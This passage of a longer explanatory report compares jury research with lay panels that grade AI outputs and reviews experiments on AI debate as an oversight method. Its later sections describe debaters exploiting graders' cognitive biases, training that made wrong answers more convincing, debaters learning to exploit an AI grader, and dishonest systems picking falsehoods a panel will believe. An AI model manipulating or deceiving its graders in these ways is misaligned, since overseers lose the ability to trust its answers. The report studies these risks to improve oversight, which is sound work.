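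Panels can be small and discussions short. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)* used groups of three or four people to discuss debates between AI systems, partly to keep the procedure efficient. One minute of discussion was enough to improve the Buenos Aires crowd's estimates, but Schaekermann and colleagues cite evidence that time limits reduce the number of arguments people exchange and make discussions more polarised. A pharmacist can point out a misplaced decimal point in a few seconds, but a panel comparing two long treatment plans needs enough time for each member to report what the others may have missed.

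## What court juries show about lay judgement

A court jury is a deliberating panel of lay people. Researchers have questioned thousands of jurors and run experiments with mock juries, whose members hear an invented or reconstructed case and try to agree on a verdict. This is probably the largest body of evidence on how lay panels decide, but it rarely shows how often they are right. DNA tests have exposed some wrongful convictions, but in most trials nobody learns for certain whether the defendant committed the crime. Researchers therefore compare the jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given.

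### Judges and juries on the same trials

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 US judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials that juries had heard in their courts. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases, and when they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001. The researchers asked the judges for their verdicts before the juries returned, so that the juries' decisions could not influence the judges' answers.

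| | Both convict | Both acquit | Only the judge convicts | Only the jury convicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalven and Zeisel, trials from the 1950s | 64% | 14% | 19% | 3% |
| Eisenberg and colleagues, trials from 2000–2001 | 62% | 13% | 19% | 6% |

These figures count half of the juries that failed to reach a verdict as convicting and half as acquitting.

The overall rate of agreement hardly changed in almost 50 years, but it varied a lot between places. In the newer study, it was 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in the Phoenix area, compared with 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington, DC. Lawyers decide which cases to settle partly by guessing what local juries will do, so the four courts may have tried different kinds of cases. The lower rate in the Bronx therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its juries were less reliable.

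Judges and juries generally responded to the evidence in similar ways, and seem to have disagreed mainly because juries required more proof to convict. Eisenberg and colleagues had both rate the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7. When the judge gave the prosecution's evidence a 4, the midpoint, judges would have convicted about 65% of the time, and juries convicted about half the time. The same pattern appeared with the jurors' own ratings. The judges' verdicts were hypothetical, though, and some judges might have hesitated if their answer could have sent someone to prison.

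Juries may also disagree with judges because they apply different values. According to *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010), Kalven and Zeisel thought that close cases "liberated" juries to apply values from outside the law. For example, a jury might acquit because it thinks the law is too harsh. Whether that is a mistake depends on what juries are for, and the right to a jury trial rests partly on the idea that a jury may see a case differently from a judge. Comparing juries with judges can't show whether a jury applied different values or misread the evidence.

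Complex evidence did not seem to cause much disagreement. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of the cases that the judge found simple and 81% of those the judge found moderately complex. They agreed in only seven of the 13 cases that the judge found highly complex, but 13 cases are too few to support a conclusion. These results are reassuring about how lay people judge ordinary criminal evidence, such as testimony from a witness who may be lying, but they are weak evidence of how lay people would handle a technical AI output.

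### Estimating how often juries are right

Agreement doesn't directly show how accurate graders are, but Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, found a way to estimate one from the other. In its simplest form, his method assumes that judge and jury are equally accurate and make independent errors. If each is right with probability p, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

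agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

Excluding hung juries, judge and jury agreed in 76.9% of trials in the newer study. The square root is √0.538, or about 0.73, which makes p about 87%. The same calculation gives 89% for Kalven and Zeisel's trials. The equation has a second solution, in which judge and jury are each right only 13% of the time, so Spencer also had to assume that both do better than chance.

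Spencer argues that these estimates are probably too high. Judges know more law and sometimes more about the defendant, so they may be more accurate than juries. If judges were right ten percentage points more often, the same rate of agreement would imply that the juries in the newer study were right only 82% of the time. Judge and jury also hear the same witnesses. If a convincing liar misleads both, they will agree on the wrong verdict, and their agreement will still raise the estimate of accuracy.

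This method allows for the judge being wrong, so it is fairer to lay people than scoring them against an expert's answers. But the 87% upper limit still depends on an assumption about whether judges or juries are more accurate. If juries were ten points more accurate than judges, the limit would be 92%. Spencer's more detailed statistical models, which used the ratings of the evidence, estimated that judges were two to five points more accurate, but the margins of error were large enough that juries could have been more accurate.

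Those models also gave different error rates for innocent and guilty defendants. In one of them, juries convicted 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones, while judges would have convicted 37% of the innocent and acquitted 2% of the guilty. The sample was small, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they show why a single accuracy rate isn't enough to choose between graders. A developer worried about dangerous answers would care more about how many of them a panel passes than about its overall accuracy.

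Spencer acknowledges that the models don't account for evidence that is strong but misleading. A convincing error in an AI output is the equivalent, so his estimates can't show how well a lay panel would catch one.

### Jurors, judges and scientific evidence

Statistical evidence can mislead jurors even when every number is correct. Suppose one person in a million has the DNA profile found at a crime scene, and the defendant has it too. In a country of 50 million people, about 50 would have the profile, so the match alone doesn't show which of them left the DNA. A juror would therefore be wrong to take one in a million as the chance that the defendant is innocent.

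Laboratories also make mistakes. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 100 comparisons, an innocent suspect has about a one-in-100 chance of a reported match, however rare the profile is. In mock-jury experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler and colleagues found that people who heard both the rarity of the profile and the laboratory's error rate tended to give the error rate far too little weight.

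Lay graders could easily make similar mistakes about AI outputs. A chatbot might tell a patient that a positive result on a 99% accurate test means a 99% chance of having the disease. If the disease is rare, the real chance may be much lower, but most lay panel members would probably find the answer clear and sensible.

A legal education doesn't prepare judges to assess scientific evidence either. Since the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, federal judges have had to decide whether such evidence is reliable before a jury hears it, and many states have adopted similar rules. Two of the criteria are whether a test could show the expert's theory to be false (falsifiability) and how often the expert's method gives wrong results (its error rate). Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported this gatekeeping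 role, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% a clear understanding of error rate.

A judge who can't explain falsifiability may still notice that an expert has no data. Jurors were not asked the same questions in the survey. According to CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, judges tend to underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lay people, lawyers and some forensic practitioners do. Judges who reported more scientific training also reported excluding more evidence, although this doesn't show that they excluded the right evidence.

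Judges are experts in law but may be lay people in science. Professionals who grade AI outputs can be in the same position. A family doctor who grades a chatbot's summary of a drug trial may know the drug well and still miss an error in the statistics.

### Do jurors follow instructions?

A US criminal jury may convict only if the prosecution has proved its case "beyond reasonable doubt". In most civil cases, such as a claim for damages, the claim need only be more likely true than not. Eisenberg and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Rita James Simon and Linda Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express each standard as a probability. The judges' answers averaged 89% for criminal cases and 61% for civil ones. The jurors' answers averaged 79% and 77%, which suggests they saw little difference between the two standards.

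If jurors applied those numbers in court, they would convict more readily than judges, but real juries convict less readily. Perhaps people who can't turn a phrase into a percentage still understand that they must be very sure before they convict. The sample of 25 jurors was also small. But in another experiment that Eisenberg and colleagues cite, changing the legal standard made no difference to students' mock verdicts, so the doubts about instructions don't rest only on the percentages.

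Developers could apply this by testing whether instructions change graders' decisions, instead of asking graders whether they understand them. They could tell one group to pass a medical answer if it is probably safe, and another to pass it only if it is almost certainly safe. If both groups pass the same share of answers, the graders are probably applying their own standard.

### How often the first majority wins

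If eight members of a jury favour conviction at the start and four favour acquittal, the jury will probably convict. *Jury Deliberation* estimates, from mock juries and studies of real trials, that about 90% of juries reach the verdict the initial majority preferred. In the real trials, researchers had to reconstruct the first vote afterwards, and jurors may have influenced one another before they took it.

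Laughlin's findings suggest a reason. A juror can seldom demonstrate guilt or innocence, so it matters more how many people are on each side.

The majority's success doesn't show that the minority gave in to pressure. *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, an analysis of 3,000 jurors by Hannaford-Agor, Garvey and colleagues, showed that the stronger the evidence against the defendant, the more likely a juror was to vote guilty at first. Evidence that has convinced eight jurors may well convince the other four once they have discussed it.

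Discussion could also be worthwhile even if it changes only one verdict in ten, depending on which verdicts change. But researchers usually can't tell whether those verdicts changed for the better.

### The same outrage, different sums of money

Juries have particular trouble deciding how much money to award. The judges quoted in *The Survival of the Jury* (Lerner, 2025) blame this partly on the lack of clear rules. Punitive damages are a good example because they punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim for a calculable loss.

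Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, asked 899 people eligible for jury service to judge cases about harmful products. People of different races, sexes, ages, incomes and levels of education largely agreed about how outrageous the companies' behaviour was and how severely the companies should be punished. They agreed especially closely when ranking the cases, but they chose very different sums for punitive damages.

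A dollar scale has no upper limit, and jurors have no guidance on how large a "severe" punishment should be. Suppose three jurors all rate a company's behaviour 5 out of 6, but one translates this into $200,000, another into $1 million and the third into $20 million. The average award is about $7 million, mostly because of the third juror, although all three think the company behaved equally badly.

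Exxon funded Sunstein and colleagues while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so it had an obvious interest in research that made juries look erratic. They say that Exxon bore no responsibility for the analysis. Real awards also appear more orderly than the experiment suggests. Theodore Eisenberg, who later led the study of judges and juries, found with colleagues that the logarithms of real punitive awards were fairly predictable. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between $100,000 and $1 million is the same as that between $1 million and $10 million. Sunstein and colleagues accept this finding but reply that companies pay in dollars, so a tenfold difference matters a great deal to them.

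In *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), mock juries tended to settle on higher awards than their members had favoured before discussion, and the awards became less predictable. The paper calls this a severity shift and suggests that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive. For example, it is hard to answer a juror who says that a large company won't notice a small fine. When juries instead rated how severe the punishment should be on a limited scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

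*Punitive Damages*, a book about experiments with more than 600 mock juries, reports that jurors also tended to ignore judges' instructions and that the amount the plaintiff requested influenced them. The influence of the request was presumably another effect of having no natural starting point, since it gave jurors a number to start from.

### Choosing a rating scale

Graders of AI outputs can face the same problem if developers ask them to estimate in dollars the harm an answer might cause, or how many times better one answer is than another. Two graders may agree that an answer is bad but choose numbers that differ by a factor of 100. A scale with fixed ends and a description of each score would be better, and ranking the answers may be enough to compare models.

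Sunstein and colleagues found that people using a limited scale tended to place a case near the middle when they saw it on its own, which made it harder to distinguish serious cases from minor ones. They suggest giving jurors a fixed set of example cases for comparison. A developer could likewise show graders example answers that deserve a 1, a 3 and a 5. Using the same examples every time would also make grades depend less on the answers a grader had just read.

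Sunstein and colleagues also propose letting juries rate how severe a punishment should be and then converting the rating into dollars with a formula based on the views of the wider population. For an AI system, lay graders could rate how offensive an answer is, and a separate rule could determine which ratings block a release. This would stop each grader from inventing their own rule. The developer would still have to justify the rule, and a fixed scale would not remove real differences in standards, such as the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries.

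### How far a trial resembles grading

Three features of a jury trial could help people who grade AI outputs. Each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case, so jurors don't have to find every flaw themselves. Jurors can also draw on one another's memory and attention. Benjamin Chew, a trial lawyer quoted by Lerner, values that different jurors notice different parts of the evidence. And jurors have far more time than the three minutes that Wen and colleagues gave their graders.

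A developer could provide all three by having a panel hear arguments for and against an output before deciding. But the arguments help only if both sides present them well and lay people can follow them. Chew thinks juries are good at deciding cases about human relationships but less suited to technical ones. That is one lawyer's opinion, but it fits the evidence that lay people have trouble with statistics.

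A judge can also exclude unreliable evidence before jurors hear it. Ordinary grading lacks this step, so a chatbot's answer may contain invented statistics that nobody has checked. A developer could have an expert remove or label false claims first, but the expert would then have already done much of the factual grading.

Jurors also spend days on one case, while a grader may assess dozens of answers in a day. The grader can compare those answers with one another, which should make them less likely to rate everything near the middle of the scale. But they have less time to notice a subtle mistake and may be tired by the end.

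A jury also has a legal standard of proof, even if jurors interpret it imperfectly, whereas graders often have to decide for themselves how sure they must be before they pass an answer. The right threshold depends on how bad each possible mistake is. If passing a harmful answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, a grader should pass an answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be safe. At exactly 90%, the expected harm is the same either way, because 10% × 9 = 90% × 1. If the mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50% is enough. Two panels that read an answer the same way can reach different decisions if nobody has told them which standard to use.

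Courts also use juries for reasons other than accuracy. Lerner points out that juries can make the legal system more legitimate, protect people from biased or corrupt judges and teach citizens to make decisions together. Those are good reasons to involve the public in deciding what values a widely used chatbot should follow, but not in checking its facts.

### Juries with relevant experience

Instead of a judge or twelve randomly selected people, courts can use a jury chosen for its knowledge of the subject. In the 18th century, the English judge Lord Mansfield used special juries of merchants in complicated commercial cases and of sea captains in marine insurance disputes. Lerner suggests that juries of engineers might help in modern patent cases. Such jurors may know no more law than anyone else, but they understand the subject of the dispute. A sea captain can tell whether turning back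 in a storm was sensible, while a judge might need an expert witness to explain it.

UK employment tribunals have also used mixed panels in discrimination cases. One professional judge sits with two lay members, one from a management background and the other from a union background. Any two of the three can decide the case, so the lay members can outvote the judge. This gives the panel legal knowledge and experience of both sides of working life.

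For AI outputs, a special jury could be a group of nurses who grade a chatbot's advice about caring for patients at home. They might know enough to spot unsafe advice without consulting a specialist on every answer. A mixed panel on a chatbot's housing advice could include a housing lawyer, a tenant and a landlord. The lawyer could explain what the law allows, and the tenant and landlord would know how people on each side are likely to use the advice.

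The historical examples don't show that special juries reached more accurate verdicts than ordinary ones. People from the same trade can also share its blind spots. Merchants might accept a sharp business practice because everyone they know does it, and engineers might think an invention obvious when people outside their field would not. A developer that picks the panel could choose members likely to favour its model, much as lawyers try to select sympathetic jurors. Drawing members at random from a larger pool of qualified people would make this harder, and including people with opposing interests would make a shared blind spot easier to notice.

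## Lay panels that hear AI systems argue both sides

In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a procedure called debate, meant to help people grade AI outputs in the way that opposing lawyers help a jury. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and reply to each other, and a grader then decides which answer is right. Debate is meant for tasks that the grader knows less about than the systems do, which is usually the case when lay people grade technical content.

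In a debate about the shop owner's sorting code, for example, one system would defend `prices.sort()` and the other would suggest running it on 5, 30 and 8. The grader would only have to run that test to see which was right.

The proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. That is plausible when the refutation ends in something the grader can check, but less so when both systems cite facts she can't check or when an argument is too complicated for her to find the flaw. In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras study the theory of debates that break a complex problem into simpler ones, which should be easier to grade.

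### One adviser or two opponents

Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer while the grader asks it questions. The adviser must defend the right answer in about half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. This setup is meant to resemble ordinary grading, in which the grader hears only the case for an output.

In early experiments, debate often helped because the debaters could see something the grader couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI systems read a science-fiction story and argue about it before graders who had not read it. Human graders were more accurate than AI graders in every version of the procedure. But a debater in such an experiment can help just by quoting the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako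 and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the grader can see the passage too.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, tested debate without a hidden text. The researchers chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false.

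The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept the responses of 507, though the figures for the separate conditions add up to 493. Participants could not look anything up. Each first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs to see whether debate corrected false beliefs without undermining true ones.

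Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, they either questioned one adviser or read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Claude Opus 4.5 played the adviser and both debaters. Participants then chose between the statements again. Some of those who had read a debate discussed it with other people or with two AI models before giving a third answer.

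| Condition | Size | Right at first | Right after the adviser or debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a different question on the same development | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
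| Majority vote after a debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote after a debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Only the increases in accuracy in the debate condition and under each of the two kinds of voting were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### How much of the gain came from the debate?

The debate group began at 41.3%, below the 50% that guessing would produce, while the adviser group began at 51.3%. A group that starts low through bad luck tends to improve when its members answer again, so the debate may not have caused the whole 16-point rise. The groups were also so small that chance could easily produce the gap between their final scores, 57.6% for the debate group and 48.8% for the adviser group.

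Most people who changed their minds after the debate switched to the right answer. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer (35%), and only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one (11%). If people had just been guessing again, the two proportions should have been similar. They were similar in the adviser group, where 16 of the 39 people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer (41%) and 18 of the 41 who were right switched to the wrong one (44%). The adviser changed more minds than the debate did, but about equally in both directions.

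The people who later took part in discussions also answered, read a debate and answered again before they talked to anyone, so their results provide a check. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one condition and 3.8 in the other. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so about ten points is a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen.

In the debate group, accuracy among people who started with a false general belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more than half the time.

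Some of the reference answers may be wrong, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have specialists verify them. One statement they marked false is that the United States publicly funded research on supersonic passenger flight and later gave up because it was not viable. But the US government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971, so a participant who knew this could reasonably have chosen the "false" answer.

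### Voting and discussion after a debate

Carro and colleagues calculated group decisions from individual answers instead of having groups vote. They sorted 216 people into groups of three who had read the same debate, then worked out what each group would have decided. When more confident members' answers counted for more, 47 of the 72 groups were correct (65.3%), the highest accuracy in the human experiments. A simple majority gave 45 correct groups. Weighting had the same two-group lead before anyone had read a debate.

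The gain from voting is about what Condorcet's theorem would predict. If each grader is right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 62.8% of the time, almost the same as the 62.5% observed for the simple vote. The match may be partly luck, because the groups included only two-thirds of the people who had answered a question, read a debate and answered it again.

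Discussion with other people did not improve accuracy. Of the 127 participants, 80 were right before they talked and 79 afterwards, although their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. This doesn't show that voting is better than discussion, because the voting figures count group decisions and the discussion figures count individual answers, 63% of which were already right before the discussion. A fair comparison would count the same groups' votes before and after a discussion.

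The discussions were also short, and members had little new information to share. Two to four people typed messages in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes, while one of the researchers encouraged everyone to take part. In Buenos Aires, one minute of talk helped, but only when the researchers averaged the answers of several groups. In the debate experiment, the members of a group had all read the same debate and couldn't look anything up, so few of them would have known a relevant fact that the others didn't, and hardly anyone could have demonstrated the right answer. Discussion might help more if each member had checked a different claim from the debate beforehand.

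### Keeping only the confident answers

A developer could accept a lay grader's verdict only when the grader is confident, and send the other cases to someone else. People in the debate and human-discussion conditions, who had read a debate, were right 61.3% of the time overall. Accuracy rose to 74.0% when they rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100, and to 75.0% when they rated it at least 85.

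The stricter cut-off kept only 27.6% of the answers, so the developer would have to pay for another way of grading nearly three-quarters of the cases. A quarter of the confident answers would still be wrong. These figures also imply that the less confident answers were right only about 56% of the time, so there would be little point in using them.

Confidence was a useful signal after a debate, but it can also rise for bad reasons. Among people who questioned the single adviser, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4, while accuracy fell slightly.

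### An adviser that is usually right

The adviser in these experiments is a weak baseline for debate because the researchers make it defend a false answer half the time, so someone who always believed it would be right only half the time. A real chatbot normally gives the answer best supported by the information it has. Elasky and colleagues therefore argue that debate should have to outperform an adviser that chooses its own answer.

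When Carro and colleagues gave their questions to AI models without telling them what to believe, the models were right 79.6% of the time before any debate. A lay grader who accepted the models' answers would have done far better than the people who read a debate. Debate can still be useful because it is meant to catch a system that is mistaken or dishonest, which a grader who accepts every answer will never do. But if the system is usually right, a procedure that lowers overall accuracy is worthwhile only if it catches some serious errors.

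Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, show how hard it is for lay people to do better than simply accepting an AI's answer. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

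Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, no better than if they had accepted every answer. People were also more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote that since nothing had disputed the AI's answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

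They showed some discernment, because their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. The suggestions were also poor, and specialists thought that only 39% would help a lay person find one of GPT-4's errors. An opponent with a stake in exposing the error might have pointed to better evidence, but the experiment did not include one.

Recchia and colleagues tried a simple kind of debate in an earlier experiment with 192 people and a weaker model. People who could question the model but saw no debate were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 75% the model scored alone. The two sides never replied to each other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which such a procedure had helped people do better than they would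 with a leading model that chose its own answer.

Evidence from AI graders is more encouraging. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger AI system with a weaker AI grader on programming and logic puzzles. They compared an adviser that defended its own answer with a debate in which a second system could criticise that answer. Debate improved grading in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the grader at recognising wrong answers and the grader checked the criticism instead of just noting that the critic disagreed.

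Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies added nothing measurable. If the same is true of people, a lay panel could read an answer and one criticism of it, which would take less time than three rounds of argument. But lay graders would often be unable to do the checking that the benefit depends on. Someone who can't read code may be able to run a suggested test, but if a criticism depends on understanding the program, they have to take it on trust, as they do the answer.

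### When the better performer wins

Debate will mislead graders if they reward the more persuasive side whether or not it is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this with four detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). AI systems argued over which of two suspects was guilty, without inventing facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using persuasive techniques that exploit known biases. They strengthened the case against the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and the case against the innocent suspect in the other half. The full set had 68 debates, including four with no rewriting.

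Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for getting it right. On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques tested had a statistically significant effect by itself, so the study can't show which of them matter.

The result shows that graders can be swayed, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other debates. Liu and colleagues selected rewritten debates that were likely to work, keeping one only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way. They also never let both sides use the techniques. In a real debate, both systems would be trying to win, and their efforts might cancel out. The danger is greater if the techniques help a false case more than a true one, or if only the dishonest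 side is willing to use them.

Graders also identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But each story used only one order, and the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier. A panel can easily guard against order effects by having half its members read the arguments in the opposite order.

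Participants who correctly identified which side had used the techniques were less likely to have voted for that side (48%, compared with 63% of other participants). Recognising the techniques may have protected them. However, they were asked about this after choosing a suspect, and someone who has just rejected an argument is more likely to call it biased.

The researchers told the AI systems which techniques to use, so the study doesn't show that the systems would learn them unprompted. Two findings suggest they might. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on people's verdicts made its wrong answers more convincing. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training through debate improved a model's accuracy in mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit weaknesses in the AI model that graded them.

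*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters did, even when the human experts chose the issue, researched it in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people came to believe something true, and the AI systems had no AI opponent. They are stronger evidence against relying on one AI adviser than against debate. If an adviser misleads most of a lay panel, a member who disagrees will probably struggle to argue as well as the adviser did, whereas a second AI system can.

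Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI systems' advantage to how quickly they could produce large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. Word limits, such as the 100 words per turn in the debates about science, may therefore reduce the risk that a grader is swayed by the sheer number of claims. But too tight a limit could prevent an honest debater from explaining a complicated error.

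### Would a mixed jury be harder to fool?

According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) propose juries of graders with different backgrounds and biases, so that a debater can't win by exploiting a single weakness.

Suppose one misleading argument fools 60% of one group of people and 20% of another, and a second misleading argument does the reverse. If all 25 members of a panel come from the same group, a dishonest debater can choose the argument that works better on that group. That argument would fool a majority of the panel about 85% of the time, assuming members err independently. If the developer instead draws each member at random from either group with equal probability, each argument fools 40% of members on average and fools a majority only about 15% of the time.

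Mixing the panel helps here because the two groups have different weaknesses. An argument that fools 60% of each group would still mislead the mixed panel 85% of the time. Invented but precise statistics could have this effect, since they may impress a nurse and an engineer equally.

Carro and colleagues tested diversity only in panels of AI models. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their average accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of seven with a mix of models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. But they also gave the members of the mixed panels different invented identities, so the improvement could have come from the mix of models or from the identities. They did not test voting in mixed panels.

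The researchers did not compare more varied human panels with less varied ones. All the participants spoke English as their first language and came from the same recruitment website. When people each discussed a debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference well within the range of chance. In the detective study, everyone decided alone.

The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study also had to defend the statements they were assigned. A dishonest system that could choose its own falsehood would look for one the panel was likely to believe. To test a jury against such a system, researchers could let the debaters practise on one set of graders, then compare how often they fooled new panels of similar people and new mixed panels.

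A developer would also have to decide what kind of variety to look for in graders. People's age, nationality or home town may not predict which arguments they fall for. A more direct method would be to give potential graders some debates with known answers, see which false arguments fool each of them, and choose people who make different mistakes.
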